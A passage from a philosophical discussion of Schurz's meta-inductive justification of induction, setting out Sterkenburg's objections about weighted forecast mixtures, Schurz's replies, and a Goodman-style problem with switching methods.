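Sterkenburg objects that one can favour a method without following it. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds science has a total loss 10 lower than each of its nine rivals. With η at 0.136, science has more weight than any rival but only about 30 per cent of the total. If science's next forecast is 0.9 and every rival's is 0.1, the mixture's forecast is 0.34. If science's lead is 50 instead of 10, it has 99 per cent of the weight and the mixture's forecast is 0.89. So Schurz needs the stronger claim that science has been better *by far*, which may well be true if its rivals are horoscopes.

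Even then, Sterkenburg argues, the mathematics supports the mixture and not induction. The two give nearly the same forecast today because science has a large lead. If science started to fail tomorrow and the astrologer started to succeed, the mixture would gradually shift toward the astrologer's forecasts. We can conclude only that we should follow science for now. Sterkenburg thinks this would still be an important result, perhaps the closest anyone can get to a justification of induction.

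Schurz replies that all scientific support is "for now", because new evidence can overturn it. He takes more seriously the complaint that his argument covers only the next prediction, and extends the game to forecasts of distant events. Since nobody can wait for those, he allows tests on past events, such as ice ages, as long as the methods' designers didn't use the outcomes. If the mixture's forecasts hardly depend on the order of the evidence across many such tests with a varied enough pool of methods, he thinks we are justified in treating the events as exchangeable. He admits that laws meant to hold forever need some further principle. But inferring exchangeability from these tests also needs one, since even the longest test we can run includes no events after today.

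The limit of 33.9 applies to the total loss over 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't guarantee even the next prediction. The mixture could have an excellent total and still be badly wrong in round 1,001. As with coverage, the guarantee applies to the method and not to any one of its results. Schurz sees that justifying a method doesn't automatically justify believing what it predicts. He responds that people have to act on some probabilities, and that it is rational to adopt those of the best method available. That is a good reason for a person who must decide whether to eat the loaf, but Hume was already satisfied as an agent and was asking as a philosopher what justifies the prediction.

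Goodman's problem also arises in choosing the pool. A method could have agreed with science every day so far but predict the opposite from tomorrow. It would have the same record as science, and so the same weight. If these two methods have nearly all the weight, and science gives the next sunrise a probability of 0.9999 while the other method gives 0.0001, the mixture gives about one half. Schurz would exclude some contrived methods because they are too complicated to be worth including, but a single switch tomorrow is not very complicated. He could instead give the contrived method a smaller starting weight. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be weaker for methods that start with less weight. With logarithmic losses, a method that starts with a millionth of the total weight could beat the mixture by up to 13.8, instead of 2.3. Someone would also have to decide which methods deserve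 larger weights before any of them has a record, which is the same decision a Bayesian faces when choosing priors for rival laws.
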